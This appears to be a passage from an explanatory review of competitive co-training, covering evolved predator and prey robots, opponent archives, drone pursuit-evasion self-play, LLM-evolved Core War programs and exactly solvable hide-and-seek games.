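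This also makes the hider's learning depend heavily on the seeker's skill. If the seeker finds either nothing or everything, hiding an object behind a sofa works no better than leaving it in the middle of a table, so the hider can't learn which place is better. The hider learns most when the seeker finds some objects and misses others, so training both at once is useful here for the same reason as in OpenAI's game.

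### Measuring which side gains from training

A cross-play table of saved hiders and seekers from a game like Cache would show how much each side gained from training, but the size of each gain may depend on which side's training is counted first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained seeker finds an untrained hider's object 10% of the time, a trained seeker finds it 60% of the time, and a trained seeker finds a trained hider's object 40% of the time. If we count the seeker's training first, it added 50 points, and the hider's training then took away 20. Now suppose that the untrained seeker finds the trained hider's object 5% of the time. If we count the hider's training first, it took away only 5 points, because an untrained seeker finds so little that a better hiding place hardly matters, and the seeker's training then added 35. The seeker's success rate rises by 30 points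 overall in both cases, but the hider's contribution is four times as large in the first calculation.

In this example the seeker gained more by either method. With other numbers the two methods could disagree, and the fairest measure would then be how the result changes from when both agents are untrained to when both are fully trained.

Several versions saved close to the end of training are also needed to tell whether the gap is still changing when training stops. A single late version can show that the seeker beats hiders from the same stage of training more often than before, but not whether it made all of that progress early and then levelled off or is still improving.

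## Evolved pursuers and evaders: does the arms race make lasting progress?

Researchers used cross-play tables long before OpenAI's game. In the 1990s, they used simulated evolution to develop controllers for chasing and fleeing robots. Both sides kept changing, so without the tables the researchers couldn't tell whether either was getting better.

Simulated evolution starts with a population of controllers, usually small neural networks with random parameters. A program runs each controller and gives it a single score, called its fitness. It then copies the better controllers with small random changes and discards the worse ones. Each round is called a generation. In competitive coevolution, two populations, such as predators and prey, evolve at once, and a predator's fitness depends on the prey it meets.

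The idea of an evolutionary arms race comes from biology. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs used the comparison to describe how an improvement in one species can force an improvement in another. They also listed outcomes other than continued improvement. One side may wipe out the other, or reach its best possible form and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may get stuck at a form that no small change improves, or they may cycle forever. The early robot experiments mostly produced cycles.

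### Testing robots against their ancestors

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used the Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot. In this line of experiments, the predator could see and had to touch the prey to catch it. The prey had only infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, but its top speed was twice the predator's. Each population had 100 robots with identical bodies, and evolution set the connection strengths in their neural networks.

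A predator's fitness score was 1 if it caught the prey and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the reverse, according to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015). A predator that just missed therefore scored no better in that trial than one that never moved. Even so, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, describe a variety of efficient ways of chasing and escaping that emerged within a few generations.

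It was harder to find out whether later robots were better than earlier ones. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated chases in the mid-1990s, called this the problem of tracking the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. They proposed a plot of "current individuals against ancestral opponents". In this plot, the best robot of each generation plays the best opponents of all earlier generations, which fills half of a cross-play table. Nolfi and Floreano filled the other half by also testing robots against opponents from later generations, and called the result a master tournament.

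Testing robots against opponents they did not evolve with shows whether their skills work more generally. Researchers call improvement against current opponents local progress, improvement against past opponents historical progress, and improvement against all possible opponents global progress.

Nolfi and Floreano concluded that coevolution does not guarantee continuous improvement, because populations can return to strategies that work only against the current opponent. Cliff and Miller's populations also cycled between strategies. The abstract of *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* is more positive about the method, claiming that coevolution adapts better than simple evolution in some cases.

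### Why old tactics come back

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain cycling using four strategies that replace one another in a fixed order. The table follows this order, but its tactics and percentages are invented.

| Step | Predators | Prey | Chases that end in a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rush at the prey | Stand still | 70% |
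| 2 | Rush at the prey | Dodge at the last moment | 30% |
| 3 | Stop short and wait for the dodge | Dodge at the last moment | 70% |
| 4 | Stop short and wait for the dodge | Stand still | 30% |
| 5 | Rush at the prey | Stand still | 70% |

Whichever side changes its tactic gains 40 points, so both populations seem to improve all the time. By step 5 they are back where they started, and the predators catch the step 1 prey exactly as often as the step 1 predators did. This cycle appears as stripes in a master tournament. If the predators had made lasting progress, their catch rate would rise steadily against prey from earlier and earlier steps.

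Evolution falls into this loop because each side's tactics are similar. A predator that rushes and one that stops short differ only in the last moment of the chase, so a few mutations turn one into the other. A predator that first checks whether the prey dodges would beat both kinds of prey, but it probably needs many more changes to its network. Going back to the old tactic is easier and works just as well at the time. Biologists have found similar cycles among male side-blotched lizards, whose mating strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors.

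### Keeping a hall of fame

An obvious remedy is to keep old opponents. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed saving the best individual of every generation in an archive, the "hall of fame", and testing new individuals against all of it. A predator then loses fitness as soon as it forgets how to catch prey that stands still.

Nolfi and Floreano tried this with their robots. According to Simione and Nolfi, robots that evolved against the whole archive got better at beating the old opponents in it but were less effective than robots that evolved without an archive.

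As the archive grows, each new opponent has less influence on selection. By generation 100, a robot that faces every past champion meets the newest opponent in only one test out of 100, so countering that opponent's latest trick hardly changes the robot's fitness. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* raises the same objection, that the past counts for more and more. Simione and Nolfi add that the old opponents may be rather similar to one another, in which case robots adapt too closely to them and do badly against anything else.

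### Progress over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi wanted robots that improve against opponents they have never met. They ran their experiments for 150,000 generations and report that earlier experiments had lasted a few hundred.

They simulated the MarXbot, a round robot 17 centimetres across, in a walled arena of 3 by 3 metres. Predator and prey had the same sensors:

- 24 infrared sensors for nearby objects
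- a camera that sees in all directions and picks out the opponent's coloured lights
- sensors for the shade of the floor, which darkens towards the walls
- a sensor for collisions

The network also received the time and a measure of how tired the robot was. It had only 442 parameters, compared with about 1.6 million in OpenAI's policy.

The prey's wheels could turn at up to 10 radians per second and the predator's at up to 8.5, but tiredness lowers these limits. The simulator averages a robot's speed over the last 20 seconds, as a share of its maximum, and squares the result to get the tiredness T. It then multiplies the normal speed limit by (1 − T). A robot can therefore sustain a share f of its top speed only if f ≤ 1 − f², which means f can be at most about 0.62. A prey that never stops running is limited to about 6.2 radians per second, and a rested predator can briefly go faster than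 that. This may partly explain how the slower predator catches any prey.

A trial lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The prey's fitness is the share of this time that it survives, and the predator's is 1 minus that share. If the predator catches the prey after 40 seconds, the prey gets 0.4 and the predator 0.6. Unlike the all-or-nothing rule of the 1998 experiments, this scoring rewards a predator for catching the prey sooner and a prey for surviving a little longer.

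Each population has 80 robots. The method, which Simione and Nolfi call the generalist algorithm, improves one population at a time. When it is the predators' turn, it works as follows:

1. Sort the 80 prey into ten groups of eight, so that prey in the same group are easy or hard for the same predators. Take the fittest prey from each group.
2. For each of these ten prey, take the predator that does best against it.
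3. For 100 generations, make a copy of each of the ten predators with random changes to about 2% of its parameters (roughly nine numbers). Keep the copy if it does at least as well against the ten prey.
4. Test the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, and keep the best 80 of the 90.

The last step is the important one because seventy of the prey took no part in the evolution. A predator's results against them show whether it has learned to chase in general or only to catch the ten it met. Machine learning researchers use held-out data in the same way to detect a model that has memorised its training examples.

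When ranking the 90 candidates, the algorithm also gives more weight to results against strong opponents. Suppose one predator scores 0.5 against both a strong prey (average fitness 0.9) and a weak one (0.3), while another scores 0.2 against the strong prey and 0.9 against the weak one. The second predator has the higher plain average, 0.55 to 0.5. But if the algorithm multiplies each score by the opponent's fitness and adds the results, the first predator ranks higher, 0.60 to 0.45.

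Simione and Nolfi compared the full method with two others and ran each five times. A simplified version kept the final check but dropped the groups and the weighting. A plain version tested every robot against every current opponent and held none back.

With the plain version, neither side made lasting progress after the first 10,000 generations. The other two versions produced both historical and global progress. When the researchers matched robots from different experiments, both predators and prey from the full method did better against opponents from the other two methods than against opponents from their own. So the check against held-out opponents made progress possible, and the choice of varied opponents and the weighting made the robots stronger.

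The explanation for the plain version's failure may be incomplete. Its robots met more opponents during evolution than the others did, all 80 instead of ten. But the full method also changes the population more slowly, since at most ten of the 80 robots can be replaced in each block of 100 generations. Replacing the whole population therefore takes at least 800 generations, during which older strategies remain and the population may work partly as a short archive. Simione and Nolfi did not vary the number of robots that evolve at a time, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

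### How long the progress lasted, and for whom

The prey did better than the predators. Over the generations, the prey's fitness against their contemporaries rose while the predators' fell. In the last generation, the prey scored about 0.75, so they survived for about 75 seconds on average.

In the master tournament, prey from generation 10,000 last about 40 seconds against the final predators, and the final prey last 75, a gain of 35 seconds. The final prey last about 90 seconds against predators from generation 10,000, so the predators' evolution since then has shortened the chase by only 15 seconds. The predators improved a good deal, but their fitness fell because the prey improved more.

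The evidence for long-term progress is stronger for the prey than for the predators. Simione and Nolfi report global progress over more than 100,000 generations. They tested robots from different generations against the final opponents and checked when later robots were significantly better than earlier ones. By this measure, the prey kept improving until generation 120,000, but the predators only until generation 80,000. Predators from generation 140,000 were not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. With five runs per method, the test could easily miss a small improvement, so the predators' progress may have slowed rather than stopped.

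The prey's lead also depends on the two top speeds, which the designers adjusted so that neither side would win or lose completely. In another experiment, they raised the predators' speed to match the prey's and put a pillar in the middle of the arena, tall enough to block the view. The predators then did better overall. Prey can hide behind a pillar, but predators can also trap them there. Because the speed and the arena changed together, it's unclear which change helped the predators. The pillar made little difference to whether progress continued, since the full and simplified methods made progress in both arenas and the plain method in neither.

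The robots' movements also became more complex. Simione and Nolfi measured how much a robot changes its speed and direction from moment to moment, and with the full method this rose until about generation 90,000. Some prey learned to flee either forwards or backwards, depending on the situation. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, this ability is closer to an innovation than to a refinement, although the robots' bodies allowed it from the start.

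### Archives tried again

The archive looks more useful in a later study than it did in 1998. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), Nolfi and Pagliuca kept the same arena and speeds but gave the robots networks with a longer memory and used a more efficient evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm makes 40 slightly altered copies of a controller, estimates from their scores which changes help, and adjusts the controller accordingly. They compared four ways of choosing opponents, with ten runs of 75 billion steps each.

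They then took the best predator and the best prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The scores below are averages over these games, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

| Method | Opponents during evolution | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full archive | Ten chosen at random from all past champions | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Pruned archive | The same, but with at most 25,000 champions and the weaker ones removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
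| Shared archive | Champions from ten separate populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Ten strong current opponents, with the rest as a check | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods led to progress in the long run, but only the generalist robots improved from each phase to the next. The others sometimes got worse.

The archives probably did better than in 1998 partly because each robot met a sample of ten old opponents instead of the whole hall of fame. But a sample can still miss recent opponents. If the ten are drawn uniformly at random from the archive, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none comes from the most recent tenth of its history. The shared archive beat the full archive for both predators and prey, which suggests that the variety of the stored opponents matters as well as their number. Pruning alone made no significant difference.

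Averaged over all four methods, the prey score 0.60 and the predators 0.40, so the prey are ahead in this study too. But the gap between the best and worst methods is larger than the gap between the two sides. Against the same 40 prey, generalist predators score 0.57 to the prey's 0.43, while predators from the full archive score 0.28 to the prey's 0.72. So which side seems to have the advantage depends heavily on how well each one trained, even when the bodies and the arena stay the same.

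Even the best robots had weaknesses. One usually effective generalist predator spun harmlessly in place when it met a prey from another run that moved back and forth. Another prey neutralised a predator by circling it counterclockwise, which repeatedly triggered the same easily avoided attack. Nolfi and Pagliuca say that such failures were rare, but unlike Wang and colleagues, who tested KataGo this way, they did not train new opponents to look for them. The robots' scores against each other's champions are therefore good evidence of general skill, but they don't show how easily an opponent trained to exploit the robots could beat them.

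### Attackers and defenders

Recent studies outside pursuit have also found that the choice of opponent matters a great deal. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained four defenders against an attacker that designs enemy units and sends them down the lanes of a board. The defenders always lose eventually, so Hill measures how long they survive. After 500 episodes they lasted 83 steps, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. Hill reports that survival rose unevenly during training, with dips when the attacker found something new, but his published curve illustrates this pattern and does not plot data from a run. He also describes a possible loop in which the attacker sends units down both edges of the board, the defenders spread out, the attacker responds by placing a tough unit in front of a dangerous one in a single lane, and the defenders gather there.

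When Hill trained each side alone against an opponent that acted at random, that side learned much less. The attacker used the two-edge attack in 13.7% of games, compared with 94% when both sides learned, and defenders spread out in 13.2% of games instead of 92.6%. These games were also much shorter (14 steps instead of 83), which left less time for any tactic, but the two-edge attack was still about four times rarer per step. These results show that a very weak opponent teaches little, but not what happens when one side stops learning after it has become good, because Hill did not test a frozen expert.

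### Programs that fight for memory

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for Core War. In this 1984 game, two or more programs called warriors share a computer's memory, and each tries to make the others crash. The method starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model repeatedly rewrites programs, the method keeps those that do best against the earlier champions, which never change, and the best one becomes the new champion.

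The warriors became more general across rounds. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written programs that had not served as training opponents, and the share that a warrior beat or tied rose, averaged over 96 runs. One of the best warriors from the full method beat or tied about 85% of these programs, compared with only about 28% for warriors evolved against a single human-written program. The gains became smaller with each round. Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their code did not. This trend in behavior was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

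Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, which are sets of three warriors in which each beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

However, warriors that trained only against the latest champion still became more general, whereas Simione and Nolfi's plain method produced no lasting progress. One likely reason is that *Digital Red Queen* began every round's search from all the earlier champions. Even a warrior that never fought the old champions could inherit their code, so the method kept past strategies in its starting code as well as among its opponents.

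## Drones and robots that chase, evade and hide, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several groups have trained small drones to chase and escape from each other, keeping old versions of both sides as opponents, as researchers did with the evolved robots. The pursuers and evaders are quadrotors (drones with four rotors) with the same flying abilities, whereas Simione and Nolfi's prey had a higher top speed than the predators. Most of the policies control thrust and rotation rate directly, which allows sharper manoeuvres than choosing a speed and leaving the rest to an autopilot.

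### Plain self-play and the evader's collapse

In *AgilePE*, one pursuer and one evader fly in a space of 6 by 6 by 3 metres. The pursuer tries to get close to the evader while keeping it inside a cone-shaped field of view, and the evader tries to leave the cone. Tang and colleagues measure the in-view rate, the share of time the evader spends inside the cone.

The pursuer's main reward rises as it gets closer to the evader, but only while the evader is in the cone. Otherwise the program treats the distance as the maximum, so the pursuer gains nothing from being near an evader it can't see. The evader receives the opposite reward. Both drones also lose reward for speeding, flying near a wall, coming too close to each other and making jerky movements, so only the main reward is zero-sum.

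Tang and colleagues first tried plain self-play, in which the newest pursuer always trains against the newest evader. The in-view rate swung early in training, then settled above 90% in every run. They call this a strategy collapse. The evader stopped finding new defences, and the pursuer, which was already winning, faced little pressure to improve.

A high rate alone doesn't prove a collapse, since the rules might favour the pursuer. Matches against scripted opponents, which follow fixed rules, are better evidence. A scripted pursuer kept the learned evader in view 6% of the time after 5,000 and after 10,000 training steps, but 50% of the time after 30,000, so the evader had forgotten how to escape a simple pursuer. The learned pursuer kept a scripted evader in view 49% of the time after 1,000 steps and 42% after 30,000, so its large lead over the learned evader came mostly from the evader's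 decline.

### Sampling old opponents

The usual remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against a pool of the other side's past versions. In *AgilePE*, each round adds a new pursuer and a new evader to their pools. Half of the simulated arenas train the pursuer against stored evaders, and the other half train the evader against stored pursuers. Each stored opponent is equally likely to be chosen. The opponents stay fixed while the learner trains, and the learner loses reward if it forgets how to beat older ones, as with the archives of evolved robots.

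Equal sampling spends many games on opponents that the learner already beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play draws the harder ones more often. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a pursuer meets stored evader e as

P(e) = f(x_e) / (sum of f(x) over all stored evaders), with f(x) = (1 − x)².

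Here x_e is the pursuer's average score against that evader. A catch at time t in a game of maximum length T scores 1 − t/T, so a catch 2 seconds into a game with a 10-second limit scores 0.8. The pursuer scores 0 if it crashes or the evader escapes, and 1 if the evader crashes. The same rule applies when the evader trains, but its score is 1 minus the pursuer's.

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2025) uses a milder version that splits 70% of the probability equally among all opponents and the other 30% according to the square of their difficulty. Tang and colleagues describe sampling in proportion to the failure rate, which corresponds to f(x) = 1 − x. The table compares these rules for an invented pool of three evaders, with difficulty defined as 1 − x.

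| Pursuer's score against the evader | Equal sampling | Proportional to failure | Proportional to failure squared | 70/30 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 36% | 28% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 57% | 71% | 45% |

The squared rule rarely picks the easy opponent, which saves time but risks the forgetting that the pool is supposed to prevent. Gavin and Bronz also play half of their games against the latest opponent, whatever its score. In another passage, Tang and colleagues write that their pursuer concentrates on evaders it already defeats well, but elsewhere they describe the opposite. Concentrating on evaders it fails against makes more sense, because they say they aim to focus on the most challenging opponents.

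### Reading the AgilePE tables

The cross-play tables show how each saved pursuer performs against each saved evader, from version 0 to version 6. With equal sampling, the final pursuer tracks more of the evaders well than early pursuers do, and the final evader escapes early pursuers better than its predecessors did. With prioritised sampling, the final pursuer's rate stays above 82% against every earlier evader, and late pursuers have higher rates against early evaders than they do with equal sampling.

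Each number in the table is an in-view rate, so higher numbers favor the pursuer. A rate of over 82% suggests that the newest pursuer is well ahead of the newest evader. The pursuer's row shows little about how much the evaders improved, which is clearer from the results against scripted opponents.

| Version | Evader, equal sampling | Evader, prioritised | Pursuer, equal sampling | Pursuer, prioritised |
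|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| 1 | 6% | 7% | 26% | 64% |
| 2 | 5% | 34% | 30% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 58% | 66% | 75% |
| 4 | 3% | 58% | 82% | 84% |
| 5 | 3% | 58% | 78% | 88% |
| 6 | 5% | 30% | 81% | 88% |

With equal sampling, the in-view rate rises to about 81%. Tang and colleagues credit the evader with this rise, but a higher in-view rate is worse for an evader. The numbers make sense if they belong to the pursuer, as in this table. The rate is 16% when two scripted drones play each other, so the learned pursuers became much better than the scripted one.

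Prioritised sampling helped the pursuer but hurt the evader. The scripted pursuer saw the evader 8% of the time at first and 58% from version 3 to version 5. Tang and colleagues describe the evader as slightly more vulnerable to simple opponents in exchange for doing better against sophisticated ones, but a 50-point increase is large. The evader probably met too few simple pursuers to remember how to escape them. Part of the final pursuer's 82% may therefore come from weak evaders, as with plain self-play.

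The measure also affects the balance between pursuer and evader. If an evader crosses in front of the pursuer at speed v and distance d, the pursuer has to turn at v/d radians per second to keep facing it. At 2 metres per second, that is about 115 degrees per second from 1 metre away, but 38 degrees per second from 3 metres. The reward encourages the pursuer to move closer, which makes the evader harder to keep in view. Evaders exploited this by dashing behind the pursuer, waiting for it to start turning and then circling to stay in its blind spot. A pursuer facing an evader that spun quickly learned to keep its distance and make small corrections.

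A larger arena might help the pursuer keep the evader in view from far away but make it harder to get close, though this is a guess because Tang and colleagues report results for only one size. They also flew the policies on real drones without further training. The evader again dashed behind the pursuer, and it escaped from view by moving rapidly from side to side. They don't give win rates for these flights.

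### Thirteen generations of pursuers and evaders

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues first posted their study in June 2025 and later revised and extended it. The pursuer has to come within a short distance of the evader before time runs out, and it doesn't matter which way either drone faces. The two sides take turns learning, and while one learns, its opponents stay fixed. These opponents include simple scripted ones as well as learned ones.

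In the revised study, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared training with the prioritised pool to training against only the latest opponent, averaging three runs of 13 generations for each. They played every generation of pursuers against every generation of evaders. With the pool, the win rates form a clear triangle, as later pursuers still catch old evaders while adapting to new ones. The pattern is weaker with only the latest opponent, which they attribute to forgetting and to cycling like that of the evolved robots.

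The first version of the study gives exact capture rates over six stages of training, and the table shows the rates for the pursuers at the last stage. Each rate matches a whole number of games out of 256, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

| Evader | Pursuer trained with a pool | Pursuer trained against the latest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers in place | 98% | 64% |
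| Flies in circles | 99.6% | 81% |
| Flees by a fixed rule | 81% | 47% |
| First learned evader | 63% | 69% |
| Second learned evader | 57% | 16% |
| Third learned evader | 43% | 18% |

Only the first three rows compare the pursuers directly, because each method produced its own learned evaders. The pursuer that trained against the latest opponent missed more than a third of the evaders that hovered in place, although the first pursuer in the same run had caught 98% of them. Training against the pool prevented this, but contrary to the study's claim, progress was not strictly monotonic. The pool-trained pursuers' capture rate against the rule-based evader fell from 89% to 68%, rose to 85%, then fell to 81%.

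Evaders improved too, since the final pursuer trained with the pool caught each new learned evader less often than the one before. In the newest pair, the pursuer caught the evader 43% of the time, which is fairly close to even. In the newest pair from the other method, it did so only 18% of the time, leaving the evader well ahead. Both runs used the same drones and rules, so the 25-point difference reflects how the two sides trained.

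The revised study tests each method's final pursuer and final evader against the final opponents from the other methods, and its "Balanced" score is the lower of the two win rates. A method whose pursuer wins 90% of its games and whose evader wins 20% scores 0.20. The score doesn't measure whether pursuers and evaders are evenly matched. The prioritised pool scored 0.59, a pool with equal sampling 0.40 and training against the latest opponent 0.27. When the games began from 60 different arrangements of the drones, the scores fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15, respectively.

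### Time, space and control

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested how much the length of the game matters by extending games from 10 to 20 seconds, with starting positions throughout the arena. The prioritised pursuer's capture rate rose from 43% to 44% against a mixture of learned evaders, and from 71% to 74% against an evader controlled by a formula that pushes it away from the pursuer and the walls. An evader that survives the first few attempts therefore usually survives the rest of the game, and a 10-second time limit does little to protect it.

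They also retrained the policies in an arena 1.5 times as large in each dimension (about 3.4 times the volume) and extended the games to 15 seconds. The learned evader escaped from a scripted pursuer 86% of the time, up from 68%. The learned pursuer still caught the formula-driven evader 71% of the time. More space helped the evader in the first comparison, and the longer game may have offset that advantage in the second. The separate effects of arena size and game length are unclear because both changed together.

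The control method made a bigger difference. In the first version of the study, some policies commanded rotation and thrust, and others commanded only velocity. Drones using rotation and thrust commands reached 12.9 metres per second, compared with 10.5 for those using velocity commands, and could turn about twice as fast. A pursuer using rotation and thrust commands caught an evader using velocity commands in 57% of games. With the control methods swapped, the pursuer caught the evader in only 14%.

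The rewards also affect the balance between pursuer and evader. In the first version, the pursuer gets a small reward for every step in which it moves closer, while the evader is rewarded for surviving, whatever the distance. The revised version also discourages the pursuer from hitting the evader faster than a safe limit of 1.5 metres per second. This rule protects the drones but may reduce the pursuer's wins, since a pursuer that could ram its target at full speed would probably catch more evaders.

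Evaders also benefit when the pursuer knows less. In simulation, a pursuer that could see the evaders' positions but not their velocities took longer and caught fewer of them. In the real flights, the pursuer's course fitted the evader's current position less well than the position it would reach in 0.3 seconds if it kept going the same way. The researchers conclude that the pursuer uses the evader's motion to intercept it, but that this doesn't prove it makes an explicit prediction.

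### The hardware flights

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues then tested the policies on two small quadrotors, with no further training, in 42 flights of up to 12 seconds. An external camera system supplied the drones' positions. The prioritised pursuer caught its target in 27 of 31 flights, including all ten against evaders that hovered or circled. The prioritised evader escaped in eight of the 11 flights against other pursuers, three of which had a person at the controls.

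When the two prioritised policies met, the pursuer won all five flights, in 4.3 seconds on average. At the 43% win rate from the simulation with varied starts, it would win five in a row only about 1.5% of the time. But conditions differed on hardware. A capture counted at 15 centimetres instead of 10, because the drones' propeller guards could touch before their centres came any closer, and the drones always started about 3 metres apart near the middle of the arena. The flights show that the policies work on real drones, but five are too few to show that real flight favours the pursuer.

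### Three pursuers with nets

In Gavin and Bronz's game, three drones, each carrying a circular net, try to catch one evader within 10 seconds. The table shows the share of games that end in a catch when teams trained by plain and prioritised self-play meet, over 10,000 games per cell.

| | Evader from plain self-play | Evader from prioritised self-play |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuers from plain self-play** | 51% | 23% |
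| **Pursuers from prioritised self-play** | 93% | 88% |

The prioritised policies are better than the plain ones in both roles. The prioritised evader is harder for the same pursuers to catch, and the prioritised pursuers catch the same evaders far more often. However, the plain pair looks almost even, while the prioritised pair looks very lopsided. In *AgilePE*, by contrast, plain self-play produced the more lopsided pair.

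The 88% also depends on rules that favour the pursuers. The arena measures 32 by 32 by 16 metres, but the evader loses reward if it leaves a central zone of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, about 5% of the volume. Gavin and Bronz added this rule because the evader had learned to fly close to the walls, which the pursuers avoided because they risked leaving the arena. The pursuers then learned to push the evader towards the edge of its zone and wait for it to turn back. OpenAI's designers also removed a tactic that protected one side, in their case on the endless plane.

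The pursuers also benefit from outnumbering the evader. They usually attack one after another, with one rushing in while the others wait for the evader to dodge, and a pursuer that attacks alone usually fails. However, the 88% comes from only one pair of policies, and a new evader trained just to beat these pursuers, as in an exploitability test, might escape more often.

### Making a hider reveal its route

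In these drone games, the evader's position is usually known and the hard part is reaching it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies a seeker that can't always see the hider and has to work out where the hider is going. Both are small wheeled robots with forward-facing cameras. The hider follows a private route to a hiding place, and a person can drive it with a joystick. If the hider sees the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive move and then returns to its route.

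The seeker knows all the routes the hider might be taking, six to eight depending on the map, but not which one it has chosen. It begins by treating them as equally likely. Each time it sees the hider move, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new probability of a route = (old probability × chance of this move on that route) / (sum of the same product over all routes).

Suppose the hider could take eight routes, each with a probability of 1/8. If all eight go straight down a corridor, seeing the hider go straight doesn't change the probabilities. If three of them turn left at the next junction and the hider turns left there, each of those three has a probability of 1/3 and the other five have 0. Ghose and colleagues call places like this junction critical decision points, and find them in advance by comparing the moves that the routes require at every place on the map.

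A passive seeker sees the hider at a critical decision point only by luck. The active seeker tries to bring the hider to one by planning five steps ahead, weighing how close it will be to the hider, how close the hider will be to a critical decision point, and how probable each route is. It may show itself so that the hider flees towards a junction, then move out of the hider's view and watch as the hider returns to its route, revealing it.

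In four simulated environments, this seeker caught the hider faster than one that explored at random and one that drove towards the hider whenever it saw it. On real robots, it took 27 time steps on average over 30 trials, compared with about 66 for random exploration and 51 for direct pursuit. Direct pursuit does badly because it keeps triggering the hider's evasive move, which is the same whatever route the hider is following, so the seeker learns nothing about the route. Unlike passive watching, active probing gives the seeker some control over which of the hider's moves it sees.

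The hider is much more limited than the evaders in the drone studies. It can't learn, it keeps the same route throughout the game, and in the real trials one of the researchers drove it along a route from the known set. If the hider took a route outside the set, the seeker's probabilities would still add up to 100%, so the seeker could become confident in a wrong answer. If the hider chose at random at every junction, the seeker could learn each turn as it happened but couldn't predict the next one. Ghose and colleagues list the need for a known set of strategies as a limitation and suggest learning the strategies from demonstrations or generating them with language models.

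## Hiding games that can be solved exactly

A seeker cannot predict the route of a hider that chooses it at random. Nobody can calculate how much this helps the hider in the drone and robot games, but smaller hiding games can be solved exactly.

### Four boxes

In one such game, the hider picks one of m spots, and the seeker then checks k of them without knowing the hider's choice. The game's value to the seeker is its chance of finding the hider when both play perfectly.

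If the hider picks each of the m spots with probability 1/m, the seeker finds it with probability k/m, whichever k spots it checks. If the seeker chooses its k spots uniformly at random, each spot has a k/m chance of being checked, so the seeker finds the hider with probability k/m wherever the hider is. The seeker can therefore guarantee a k/m chance of success and the hider can prevent anything higher, so the value of the game is k/m.

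Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, point out that such a guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy. The seeker may know that the hider picks a spot at random, but not which one. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value of this kind, provided the players may randomise.

With four boxes, the value is 25% if the seeker can open one box and 50% if it can open two. The table shows how often the best possible seeker finds each of three different hiders.

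| Hider's chances of using each box | Seeker opens one box | Seeker opens two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 25% each | 25% | 50% |

The hider improves from row to row. When the seeker opens one box, the hider's exploitability falls from 75 points to 15 and then to zero, where it can't improve any further. The seeker gains an ability between the middle and last columns, which makes even a perfect hider twice as likely to be found.

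New abilities can also help the hider. If it can secretly move to a new random box between the seeker's two looks, the seeker misses both times with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so the seeker's chance of finding it falls from 50% to about 44%. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026), the hider sees the beginning of the seeker's route and can then change its hiding place for a penalty. This helps only if the seeker varies its route, because otherwise the hider already knows it. Suppose a seeker opens two different boxes at random and the first is empty. A hider in one of the other three now has a one-in-three chance of being found, which it can avoid by moving into the open box. The move is worth making if the penalty is less than a third of what the hider would lose by being found.

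Linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, can solve such games. But the number of strategies grows quickly. A seeker that checks five of 50 places can choose them in about 2.1 million ways. To handle this growth at realistic sizes, *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) uses a two-step method for a game in which the seeker can overlook what it is searching for.

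### Von Neumann's matrix

In 1953, von Neumann described a hide-and-seek game in which some places are more dangerous than others. *The Hide and Seek Game of von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) gives a simple way to solve it. The hider chooses a cell in a square grid of positive numbers, and the seeker chooses a whole row or column. If the seeker's line contains the hider's cell, the hider pays the number in that cell, and otherwise pays nothing.

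Flood's example has two rows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 10 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 2 |

A hider that always used the cell with the smallest number, 1, would lose 1 every time. The solution is to add up 1/number for each set of cells with exactly one in each row and column, then take the set with the largest sum. The cells containing 10 and 1 give 1/10 + 1 = 1.1, while the two cells containing 2 give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The value of the game is the reciprocal of the larger sum, 1/1.1 = 10/11, or about 0.91. The hider uses each cell in the chosen set in proportion to 1/number, so it hides in the 1 ten times out of 11 and in the 10 once. The seeker then earns 10/11 on average whichever row or column it searches.

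The hider does better by occasionally hiding in the most expensive cell, because then no single line always catches it. This saves the hider more than it loses through the rare payments of 10.

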